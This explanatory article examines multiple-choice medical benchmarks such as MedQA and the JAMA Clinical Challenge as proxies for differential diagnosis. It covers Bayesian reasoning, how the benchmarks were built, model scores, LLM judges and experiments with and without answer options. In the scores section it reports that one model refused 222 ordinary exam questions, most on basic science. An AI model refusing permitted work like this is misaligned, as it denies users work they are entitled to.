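# Multiple-choice medical benchmarks as a stand-in for differential diagnosis

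## Differential diagnosis and the multiple-choice medical question

Multiple-choice medical benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions that researchers use to measure the medical ability of AI models, mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks about the case and lists four or five possible answers, one of which counts as correct. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The English questions in MedQA, the most used of these benchmarks, follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The best models now answer about 97% of these questions correctly.

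Doctors reach a diagnosis through differential diagnosis. The term covers both the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ranked by likelihood and danger, and the process of narrowing that list. How well a multiple-choice score can stand in for skill at this process depends partly on how much of the process a multiple-choice question includes.

### The work of a differential diagnosis

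Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain. The clinician first has to think of possible causes: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux, a strained muscle, a tear in the wall of the aorta. Nobody supplies this list, and a condition the clinician doesn't think of gets no further attention. The clinician then weighs each candidate by its base rate (how common it is among patients like this one), how well it fits the findings so far, and how dangerous it is. A torn aorta is rare, but it can kill within hours, so it stays near the top of the list until there is strong evidence against it.

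The clinician then asks questions and orders tests that can best separate the remaining candidates. Each result changes the ranking of the list, and occasionally one adds a new condition. Eventually the clinician treats the patient, refers them, waits, or sends them home with instructions on when to come back. Some doubt usually remains, because removing it would take too long or cost too much. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* describes the whole encounter as a sequence of decisions that runs from symptoms and tests to treatment and long-term follow-up.

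A model can do well on one of these steps and badly on another. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models worked through clinical scenarios in which they could request further facts one at a time. They averaged 66.6% on naming the diagnosis but only 43.6% on differential reasoning (weighing competing explanations), which was the weakest component for every model. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grading against one haematologist's. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reported a similar split in April 2026, with high accuracy on the final diagnosis but poorer performance at generating the differential. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps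 went well.

### Prior and posterior probability

The weighing step has a standard mathematical form. The prior probability of a condition is its probability before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, apply it to exam questions about diagnosis, with *d* for a candidate diagnosis and *x* for the findings:

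P(d | x) = P(x | d) × P(d) / P(x)

Here P(d) is the prior, P(x | d) is the probability of seeing those findings in someone who has the condition, and P(x) is the probability of seeing them in any patient of this kind.

In a fictional example, 100 young men have painful urination. Forty have chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, 40 have an ordinary bacterial infection of the bladder, and 20 have something else. The prior probability of chlamydia is therefore 40%. Each man then has a urine culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the sample. The culture is negative in 38 of the men with chlamydia, 4 of those with a bladder infection, and 18 of the other 20. Most of the men with chlamydia test negative because a standard culture does not grow that organism. Of the 60 men with a negative culture, 38 have chlamydia, so its posterior probability is 38/60, or 63%. The probability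 of a bladder infection falls from 40% to 7%, while the probability of something else rises from 20% to 30%, although its cause is still unknown.

The posterior probability after one test becomes the prior for the next. Clinicians rarely do this arithmetic on paper, but it explains why the same finding can settle the diagnosis in one case and barely change the probabilities in another.

### The parts of a multiple-choice item

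*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes a case much like this one. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but when asked about recent travel, he mentions a trip to Cancun and one night of unprotected sex. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, sores, rash, or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood or protein, and the culture is negative.

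This description is the vignette. The question follows it, and here the task is to choose the most likely cause of the symptoms from four answer options: *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the bacterium behind chlamydia), systemic lupus erythematosus (an autoimmune disease), *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (the bacterium behind tuberculosis) and *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium behind syphilis). The first is the answer key, the option that the question writers marked as correct, and the other three are distractors.

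The item requires some diagnostic work because each distractor fits part of the case. Syphilis fits the unprotected sex. Tuberculosis of the urinary tract is a classic cause of white cells in the urine with a negative culture. Lupus can cause the same finding, and the mother's arthritis hints at autoimmune disease in the family. To reject them, the test-taker has to recognise that syphilis typically begins with a painless sore, that lupus in the kidney would normally put blood or protein in the urine, and that, given base rates, tuberculosis is a far-fetched explanation for three days of pain in a young man with a recent sexual exposure. The test-taker also has to set the diabetes aside, even though it raises the risk of an ordinary urinary infection.

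Most of the rest of the differential is done before the test-taker starts reading. Somebody has already taken the sexual history, including the one detail that the patient gave only when asked about his travels, examined him, chosen and run three urine tests, and, most importantly, drawn up the list of candidate diagnoses. The list is odd by clinical standards because it omits gonorrhoea, the infection that a doctor would most want to tell apart from chlamydia in this patient. The negative culture does not exclude gonorrhoea, which, like chlamydia, does not grow in a standard urine culture. The item only requires the test-taker to choose option A, whereas a doctor in a clinic would normally test for both infections, might well start treatment before the results came back, and would have to bring up the patient's girlfriend.

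The fixed list also changes the arithmetic. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates doesn't require it, and Jia and colleagues leave it out of their calculations. A test-taker who can compare P(x | d) × P(d) across four options will find the best of the four without working out how probable it is. Suppose that, for the fictional group of 100 men, a question offered only chlamydia and bladder infection. This would exclude the 18 men with "something else", and the probability of chlamydia after a negative culture would rise from 63% to 38/42, or 90%. Without any new fact about the patient, the increase would come entirely from the option list and the assurance that it contains the right answer.

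Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) name two limits of their own study in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. The task consisted of "selecting among options that had already been identified", and each question was assumed to contain enough information to decide, whereas a real patient's records and results may not.

### How MedQA was made

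Jin and colleagues built MedQA from medical exam questions from the US, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, which they divided at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Nearly every reported MedQA score is based on those 1,273 test questions. They describe their material as a mixture of real exams and mock tests, but their appendix lists only three sources for the English questions, all commercial exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio). The English part is therefore best thought of as practice material for the USMLE.

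To stay within copyright law, they shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which left four. This made the test easier, because random guessing now scores 25% on average instead of 20%, and the deleted option will sometimes have been the most tempting one. A five-option version is also in use, so the effect can be measured. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 74.2% with five options and 78.6% with four.

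Because the deletion was random, a distractor written to force a hard clinical distinction was as likely to be removed as one that nobody would choose.

Most of the questions describe a patient's case. In a random sample of 100 English questions that Jin and colleagues classified, 98 did so and 2 asked for an isolated fact. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 test questions as possibly referring to a missing image, though leaving these out hardly changed any model's score.

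Many MedQA questions about a patient ask for the best treatment, the next test, the mechanism of a disease or the likely outcome rather than a diagnosis. To select only diagnostic questions, Jia and colleagues searched the training set for the two most common wordings. They found 588 questions that ended "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" and 131 that ended "what is the most likely diagnosis?", a total of 719 out of 10,178, or about 7%. The true share is higher, because other wordings also call for a diagnosis. For example, this search would have missed the chlamydia item, which asks for the "most likely cause". Still, a MedQA score is an average over many kinds of question, so it doesn't directly measure a model's accuracy on diagnosis.

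Some of the other questions test diagnosis indirectly, and these deserve more credit than they usually get. In another published example, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes and a stiff leg on the same side, and the options are two immune-system gene variants, mutations in two other genes and a viral infection. The test-taker has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) and then recall that mutations in the gene SOD1 can cause it. Because the options don't name the disease, the test-taker has to make the diagnosis with little help beyond the hint in the gene names.

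Other questions contain no diagnostic problem. In one, a 67-year-old smoker who feels well visits a new doctor, and the right answer is an ultrasound scan of the abdomen. His mild cough and frequent urination don't affect the answer, which follows from American screening guidelines. They recommend one such scan, to look for a bulge in the aorta, for men of his age who have ever smoked.

### The JAMA Clinical Challenge

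Chen and colleagues thought that licensing questions rewarded textbook knowledge, so they turned for harder material to the Clinical Challenge, a series in the journals of the American Medical Association. Each article contains a real case, one question with four options and a discussion of the answer. They collected 1,524 of these articles, published between July 2013 and October 2023. They could not release the text for licensing reasons, so they supplied links and a program for downloading it.

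The cases average 371 words and numbers, counting the question and options, against 137 for MedQA. The journals pick them for difficulty and odd presentation, so they are a poor guide to what is common. The options can be very similar. In one example, a woman in her thirties has scaly red patches on her face, and all four options are fungal infections: chromoblastomycosis, hyalohyphomycosis, blastomycosis and phaeohyphomycosis. Telling these apart takes specialist knowledge. But the option list removes an earlier step, in which a doctor would have to suspect a fungus even though eczema, psoriasis and lupus are more familiar explanations for such patches.

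Chen and colleagues left out the images because they were testing models that read only text. This omission matters more here than in MedQA because about two in five cases come from ophthalmology (378) or dermatology (255), where diagnosis depends heavily on looking. A model given only the text has to rely on the case author's description of what was visible, which already includes some of the interpretation.

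The JAMA questions come in two main forms, "What is your diagnosis?" and "What would you do next?". The second is about management. It may presuppose a diagnosis, but a test-taker can sometimes answer correctly by knowing which step is safe under several diagnoses, and can still answer incorrectly after making the right diagnosis.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried on the English test questions was BioBERT-Large, an early language model trained on biomedical papers. It scored 36.7%, where guessing would give 25%. A search engine that looked for textbook passages matching the question and each option scored 36.1%. The search engine did best when a case contained distinctive terms that pointed to one disease, and did badly when every symptom was common to many diseases, which is when a differential is most needed.

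That difficulty has largely gone, at least in this format. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested four models in the summer of 2026 (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*), and Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen that September (*From Small to Large*). In October, Freyer and colleagues reported the highest score of the three studies. All the figures below are for the 1,273 four-option test questions.

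| Date | Model | MedQA score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (a 2023 version) | 78.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5 | 96.0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96.6% of the questions it answered | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

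Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the questions, most of them on basic science, and its listed score drops to 79.7% if refusals count as errors. Apart from that, the 2026 figures are too close together to rank the models. One percentage point is about 13 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 in all.

The usual human standard for comparison is the exam's pass mark of about 60%. All fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study passed, including some small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The pass mark is a low standard for comparing models with doctors. Jin and colleagues chose not to give a human score because the best medical students get nearly full marks while the weakest fail.

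MedQA no longer clearly separates the strongest models. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new ones. On its final leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), thirteen models score above 95%, led by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 96.5%. (Vals AI used its own random selection of 2,000 questions and also tested models on versions of each question with racial stereotypes added, so its figures do not belong in the table.) The benchmark still shows differences among weaker models. In *Medmarks* (2026), Warner, Grandhi and colleagues tested 61 models, many of them small, on 30 medical benchmarks. The mean score was 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA, a newer multiple-choice set at the level of specialist exams.

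The JAMA cases were much harder for models at the time. GPT-4 got 67.3% of them right in Chen and colleagues' 2024 test, and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, got 66.1%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering raised its MedQA score by four points but did not raise its JAMA score. Both models are now several generations old, so their results can't be used to predict how a 2026 model would do on the same cases.

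## Why researchers fix the candidate diagnoses in advance

A printed list of options gives the model candidate diagnoses that it would otherwise have to generate itself. Researchers still use one, partly because answers are easy to mark and other people have already written the questions, and partly because some measurements are easy with a closed list and very hard with free text. How much the list matters depends on what they want to conclude from the score.

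### Marking, materials and comparison

When the answer is a letter, a short program can mark it. Nobody has to decide whether "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer, and rerunning the program on the same outputs gives the same score. In an essay on medical AI evaluation, Qiao Jin points out that this removes the need for clinical experts to do the marking.

Fixing the options in advance can save a lot of marking work. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,154 exam questions, each in seven versions. Six versions had options, with changes such as removing the letters or moving the right answer to position D. These produced about 208,000 answers, all of which a program can check. The seventh version had no options and produced about 35,000 free-text answers. To mark these, the researchers needed two more language models, and then people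 to check samples of the marking.

Exams and journals also supply the questions, and their writers have already described the case, chosen the distractors and settled on an answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) tested models on 1,278 such cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge. It also used 2,019 dermatology consultation records from the Yale New Haven Health System, asking models for a ranked list of ten diagnoses. The researchers had to prepare these records themselves, cutting each one off before the doctor's assessment, which reveals the diagnosis, and taking the reference answer from the record. Some records contained a differential because doubt remained. Later outpatient visits did not change the reference, so a mistake at the consultation could have stayed in the answer key.

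Fixing the candidate diagnoses also lets researchers give everyone identical items. Nananukul and Kejriwal relied on this when they compared fourteen models with the exam's pass mark. Their comparison with people is less direct than it appears, because the pass mark belongs to the real exam and MedQA's English questions come from practice websites. Comparisons among models are more reliable. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 cases from five existing datasets, with the findings in the same order, so differences in the cases can't explain differences between the models.

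### A probability for every candidate

A model's answer shows which diagnosis it ranks first but not how much probability it gives each candidate. That probability is hard to measure in free text because a disease can have several names, and the model's probability for the disease is split among them. Medical terms also often take several tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, as *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) notes. When the options are fixed in advance, each diagnosis has a single letter, and researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

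From these probabilities they can calculate entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, the maximum, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.24 bits. Researchers can track this value through a consultation. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), a study of interactive diagnosis, gives the model the patient's opening information, the conversation so far and the same four options each time, and scores the probability of each option's letter. Researchers can also use these probabilities to check calibration, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

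Another use is the prediction set, a shortlist that should contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets the cut-off for the shortlist using questions with known answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives a worked example. The researchers ask a model the same question 20 times, and it picks the correct option, B, 17 times, so the question gets an error score of 1 − 17/20 = 0.15. They repeat this for a few hundred questions, sort the scores and find the value that 90% of them do not exceed, which is 0.65 in the example. For a new question, the shortlist then includes every option with an error score of 0.65 or less, meaning every option the model picks at least 35% of the time. If it picks A 8 times, B 10 times and C twice, the shortlist is A and B.

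The 90% figure holds on average, for new questions like those used to set the cut-off. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports shortlists that met their targets almost exactly, though many contained every option. If a patient's disease isn't on the original list, the shortlist can't contain it.

### Changing the evidence under a fixed list

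Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia, then answers bronchitis when researchers remove one finding from the case. The researchers know that the finding mattered, but not how much the model's support for pneumonia fell or whether its support for asthma rose. If they give the model the same candidate diagnoses both times, they can measure how its support for each one changed.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, built an experiment on this principle. They wanted to know whether models that choose the right diagnosis do so because of the right findings. They took cases from three datasets and made a candidate list for each case:

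| Dataset | Cases | Source of the candidates | Candidates per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (synthetic patients with structured findings) | 500 | The differential supplied with the case, plus the correct diagnosis if it was missing | 2–20 |
| CupCase (reports of uncommon cases) | 200 | The correct diagnosis and the dataset's distractors | 3–4 |
| MedCase (longer case reports) | 200 | The correct diagnosis and others mentioned in the written reasoning | 3–8 |

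They then broke each case into separate findings and chose eight to study in DDXPlus and six in the other two datasets. Each of the eight findings can be included in the prompt or left out, which gives 2⁸ = 256 versions of a case. Every version listed the included findings and the same lettered candidate diagnoses, and the model was instructed to answer with only a letter. Across the three datasets this makes 153,600 prompts for each model, far too many for doctors to mark.

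For each prompt, the researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model's next token would be each letter. They turned these scores into a margin, which measures how far a diagnosis *d* is ahead of its closest rival when the model sees the findings *T*:

v_d(T) = s_T(d) − max s_T(c), taken over all other candidates c

Here s_T(d) is the log probability of the letter for *d*. A positive margin means that *d* is the model's first choice. Finally, they calculated how much a group of findings *S* matters jointly, beyond what its members contribute separately:

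I_d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_d(T), summed over every subset T of S

Suppose the margin for pneumonia is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 1 with either alone, and 4 with both. The joint effect of fever and cough is then 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so together they support pneumonia more than the sum of their separate effects.

The method can pick up things that accuracy misses. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, removing the family history of the disease lowered one model's margin by 9.5 on a logarithmic scale. This means the odds of the correct diagnosis over its closest rival fell roughly 13,000-fold. Family history is a legitimate clue here, but a much weaker one than that drop implies.

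The scores also depend on the format. A model may favour a letter or a position, so Liao and colleagues checked whether their suspicious results persisted when they reworded the prompt, reordered the candidates and replaced hidden findings with "not specified". Of 300 suspicious joint effects, 220 persisted after the rewording, 180 of those persisted after the reordering, and 120 passed all three checks. The study was also limited to five small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, that had to answer immediately in one token. The leading models of 2026 usually reason at length before answering, and a probability taken from the first token would not reflect that reasoning.

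A fixed list is also useful when two parties have to exchange opinions. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, wanted an AI assistant that rarely talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis and often supplies one that the doctor has missed. They used DDXPlus cases and gave both parties the same complete list of possible diagnoses, with instructions to copy names from it exactly. The exchange goes as follows:

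1. The doctor sees the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and names the two likeliest diagnoses.
2. The assistant sees other clinical findings and writes down a probability for each diagnosis on the list. The researchers rescale these so that they add up to 1.
3. A program turns the probabilities into a shortlist. It keeps a diagnosis if 1 minus its probability falls below a threshold, with one threshold for diagnoses that the doctor named and another for the rest.
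4. The doctor sees the shortlist, revises the two diagnoses, and either stops or continues, for up to six rounds.
5. The researchers reveal the true diagnosis. If the assistant dropped a correct diagnosis that the doctor had named, the first threshold rises, which makes future shortlists more inclusive. If it didn't, the threshold falls slightly. The second threshold changes in the same way, depending on whether the final shortlist supplied a correct diagnosis that the doctor lacked.

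For a target error rate ε, a step size η and T cases, Noorani and colleagues prove that the average error rate is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT). With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the excess over the target is at most 1.1 percentage points. The proof makes no assumptions about how the doctor behaves. It does require that a program can check, without judgement, whether the true diagnosis is in a set, and the shared list makes this check trivial. Noorani and colleagues say that open-ended outputs may need another way to express uncertainty.

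This experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in place of a doctor. The researchers also tested the method on 50 people, but those people counted shapes in pictures. The medical part is therefore evidence that the algorithm works on diagnostic labels, but it provides little evidence about how doctors would respond to it.

### Free-text answers and LLM judges

The main alternative is to let the model answer in its own words and have another language model, an LLM judge, decide whether the answer matches the reference. Simple text matching isn't good enough. In ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues first compared the wording of each free-text diagnosis with the original options, and by this method alone the seven models averaged 35%. When a judge scored the answers that text matching could not settle, the average rose to 57%. Automatic similarity measures can also treat different diagnoses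 as the same. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) used a numerical measure of the distance between medical terms, and in 12.5% of MedQA cases at least one distractor was close enough to the correct answer to count as a match.

The judge in ROUNDS was GPT-5-mini. It saw the free-text answer, the question and the original options, but not the answer key or the full case, and had to pick the option that named the same condition or reply that none did. Synonyms and different stages of one disease counted as matches, but a complication of the disease did not. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions, half of them acceptances and half rejections, and agreed with the judge on 80.7% of ratings. The judge rarely rejected a good answer, with one missed match in 68 ratings. Its acceptances were much less reliable, and the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of them. Most of the rest named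 something close to the right diagnosis, such as a narrower version of it or a linked condition.

A lenient judge makes models look better at open-ended diagnosis than they are. In ROUNDS, the judge added 22 points to the average score, bringing it to 57%. If 31% of its acceptances were wrong, the average would be about 50%, though this is a rough estimate from only 35 accepted answers. In the study's main comparison, the same models averaged 76.9% with options, and harsh marking by the judge is unlikely to explain that gap. However, a clinically reasonable answer that matched none of the options counted as wrong, which would lower the open-ended score.

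Cocchieri and colleagues report a much better figure for ReMedQA. Their first judge matched free-text answers to the original options, and human annotators agreed with it on 95.5% of 300 randomly chosen answers. When it found no clear match, which happened for at most 10% of answers in each dataset, a second judge decided whether the answer was correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second judge's decisions and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. The 95.5% is not directly comparable to the 80.7% in ROUNDS. The ReMedQA sample included easy matches, whereas the physicians in ROUNDS saw only answers that text matching had failed to settle. Half of those were answers the judge had accepted, where it made most of its mistakes.

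Graders often disagree about how specific an answer should be. In *ASCENT* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 judged the same 313 diagnostic impressions and agreed on 84%. In 28 of the 49 disagreements, GPT-4.1 rated an answer too specific or too broad while GPT-5.2 marked it correct. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 as the judge raised the overall score by 8 points.

Researchers could correct for a judge's leniency if it were constant, but it varies with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 was the most lenient of three leading judges on one set of published cases, yet scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that compared judges with human experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

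When a question comes with answer options, the judge has almost nothing to decide. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, used the same judge for closed and free-form questions. The judge's estimated error rate on closed questions was 0.18%. On free-form questions, it disagreed 3.5% of the time with a human annotator, who was one of the researchers and not a clinician.

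The best argument for LLM judges is that doctors disagree too. In ROUNDS, the two physicians agreed with each other on 84.6% of answers, only slightly more often than they agreed with the judge. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of language models with panels of experts who had scored diagnoses for hospital patients. The jury's scores were closer to the original panels' scores than a second human panel's were, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. An imperfect judge may therefore be as good as the available human markers. But multiple-choice answers don't need a marker, so the format still appeals to anyone who wants to compare small differences between models.

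### MR-Bench and the choice of stability

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this choice in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They were critical of exam questions and wanted a benchmark based on real hospital records, but first they tested how stable the marking of open-ended answers would be. They took 500 samples from HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health conversations in which a language model checks answers against criteria written by clinicians, and had two different judges score the same answers from one small model. GPT-4.1, the official judge, gave 0.247, and GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.420. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.02, so chance can't account for the difference.

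Their own benchmark, MR-Bench, is therefore multiple-choice. It uses 1,000 hospital admissions, and models must either fill in missing medications or select the procedures for the admission. Each question has eight options, several of which may be correct. The incorrect options for medications include drugs known to interact badly with the right answer, while those for procedures come from other patients' records.

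This solves the problem of marking, but the answer key still depends on judgement. The key for procedures records what the hospital did, so a program will always mark a procedure taken from another patient's record as wrong, even though it might also have been defensible. The HealthBench result is also a weaker argument against open-ended diagnosis than it first appears, because deciding whether a long answer meets a set of criteria is harder than deciding whether two disease names refer to the same condition. MR-Bench gives the model the patient's diagnoses, so it tests treatment decisions rather than differential diagnosis.

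### Three uses of the format

The least demanding use of these benchmarks is to screen out weak models. Qiao Jin argues that a model scoring below 60% on MedQA should not go on to any clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam can't treat patients. Cocchieri and colleagues likewise call multiple choice a "practical and scalable screening tool". A high score only qualifies a model for harder tests. The screen has become less useful now that even some small models pass it. It can also reject a model unfairly. Some smaller models in ReMedQA did better without options than with them, so part of their difficulty was with the format.

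Researchers also use the format for controlled experiments. *The Patient Is Always Right?* adapts 1,391 cases, 527 of them from MedQA, and varies how strongly the patient believes in a particular diagnosis. Because the same case appears at each level of belief, an odd vignette or a poor distractor is present in every condition and is less likely to explain a change in the answers. Liao and colleagues rely on the same logic. These experiments can show that a finding or an opinion influences a model even if the cases don't resemble those seen in a clinic. However, the size of the effect may differ with real patients, and the cases may not represent them. For instance, *The Patient Is Always Right?* had to exclude 16.2% of the MedQA cases because the patient was under 12, unconscious or otherwise unable to give their own history.

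The most ambitious use is to claim that a high score shows competence at diagnosis. Cocchieri and colleagues note that scores near the ceiling have led to claims that models are ready for the clinic. Such a claim concerns construct validity, or whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It needs four assumptions, which the other two uses can do without or need only in part:

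- Choosing a diagnosis from a list resembles generating one. For screening, it is enough that a model which can't recognise the right diagnosis probably couldn't have produced it either. Most experiments need only a fair comparison between two conditions. A claim of competence requires success at choosing to carry over to a doctor's starting point, where there is no list.
- The score reflects the case and not the format. Experimenters can test this by reordering the options or rewording the prompt, and then discard effects that disappear, as Liao and colleagues did. A single accuracy figure includes whatever help or hindrance the format gave.
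- One answer key captures the truth. *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* (2026) makes the point that many real clinical situations have no single correct answer, and that clinicians have to weigh several conditions and their uncertainty about each. An experiment on how a finding shifts a model's preferences can proceed without a key. A claim of competence can't, because the key defines what counts as being right.
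- The vignette contains what a clinician would have, no cleaner and no fuller. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, distinguish "precise" case descriptions, in which most details bear on the answer, from "rich" ones with redundant material and "incomplete" ones where the doctor must ask for more. Most medical question sets are precise, while rich and incomplete information is common in practice. A precise vignette is too clean because someone has removed the distractions, and too full because someone has already asked the questions and run the tests.

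## Choosing a listed diagnosis and producing one unprompted

Researchers test whether success with a list of options carries over to cases without one by giving models the same cases in both formats. In most of these experiments, models scored lower without options, but the drop ranges from about 2 percentage points in one study to 39 in another. Differences between the models explain some of this range, but how researchers ran and marked the tests probably explains more.

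### How an option list changes the ranking

In the earlier chlamydia example, the option list alone raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 63% to 90%. Any list that is sure to contain the answer works in the same way, because the listed diagnoses share all of the probability in proportion to what each had before:

P(d | case, options) = P(d | case) / Σ P(o | case), summed over the listed options *o*

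Suppose a model reads about a patient who is short of breath. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. These fictional figures show the model's probabilities before and after it sees four options:

| Diagnosis | Without options | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | not listed |
| Heart failure | 0.25 | not listed |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Asthma | 0.06 | 0.24 |
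| Collapsed lung | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Lung cancer | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.15 | not listed |

Without options, the model incorrectly answers pneumonia. The four listed diagnoses had a combined probability of 0.25, so restricting the choice to them raises the probability of pulmonary embolism from 0.15 to 0.15/0.25 = 0.60, and the model chooses it. Pulmonary embolism is still 2.5 times as likely as asthma, and the model still can't distinguish it from pneumonia, as a doctor would have to.

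Better distractors would remove most of this help. If pneumonia and heart failure replaced collapsed lung and lung cancer, the options' combined probability would be 0.81. Pulmonary embolism would rise only to 0.19, and the model would be wrong in both formats. A longer list also usually helps less, because it leaves out fewer of the likely alternatives.

The formula treats the model's original probabilities as fixed, but an option can also introduce a disease that was missing from the model's reasoning. The options also show how specific the answer should be. In one question from Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the correct answer was breaks in double-stranded DNA, and a model without options answered DNA damage in general. A veterinarian who reviewed the marking called that answer borderline.

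### How much guessing explains

Some of the advantage of multiple choice is luck. Suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. The expected score is p = k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options per question, the average of 76.9% in ROUNDS corrects to (0.769 − 0.25)/0.75 = 69.2%. The average without options was 57.0%, so blind guessing accounts for about 8 of the 20 points and leaves 12 unexplained. (Some cases had five options, which makes this correction slightly too large.)

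The correction ignores partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of getting the question right, and the ROUNDS averages look more like this than like blind guessing. The models got 43% of cases wrong without options. To reach 76.9% with options, they must have answered at least 46% of those cases correctly, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

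### The paired experiments

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, introduced FreeMedQA, a set of free-response medical questions paired with multiple-choice versions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Without the options, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.43 points. Human accuracy fell by 22.29 points, so much of the effect is not specific to language models.

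ROUNDS, published in November 2026, is closer to differential diagnosis because all 1,035 of its cases ask for one. Fang and colleagues presented each case over several messages and put the question in the last one. Every model scored lower without options on every dataset, but the average gap varied widely:

| Dataset | Cases | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
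| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 174 | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| MedQA | 600 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| MedBullets (exam practice questions) | 62 | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |
| Derm-Private (cases written by dermatologists) | 99 | 86.9% | 62.2% | 24.7 |
| Derm-Public (public teaching cases in dermatology) | 100 | 79.7% | 44.3% | 35.4 |

The large gaps in dermatology fit the rescaling argument. A written description of a rash can match many skin diseases, and a list of four or five options excludes most of them. GPT-5-mini's score on Derm-Private fell from 100% with options to 84.8% without them.

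These averages come from fairly weak models that had little chance to reason. GPT-5-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, at its low setting. The instructions also let the models explain their answers briefly when no options were listed, but required an answer without explanation when there were options. This probably narrowed the gap, since a model that doesn't reason internally often does better when it writes out its reasoning.

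In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported a larger drop. For this comparison, they tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, covering treatment and factual recall as well as diagnosis. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9% overall and from 94.7% to 76.5% on MedQA alone. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, had the largest, at 40 points.

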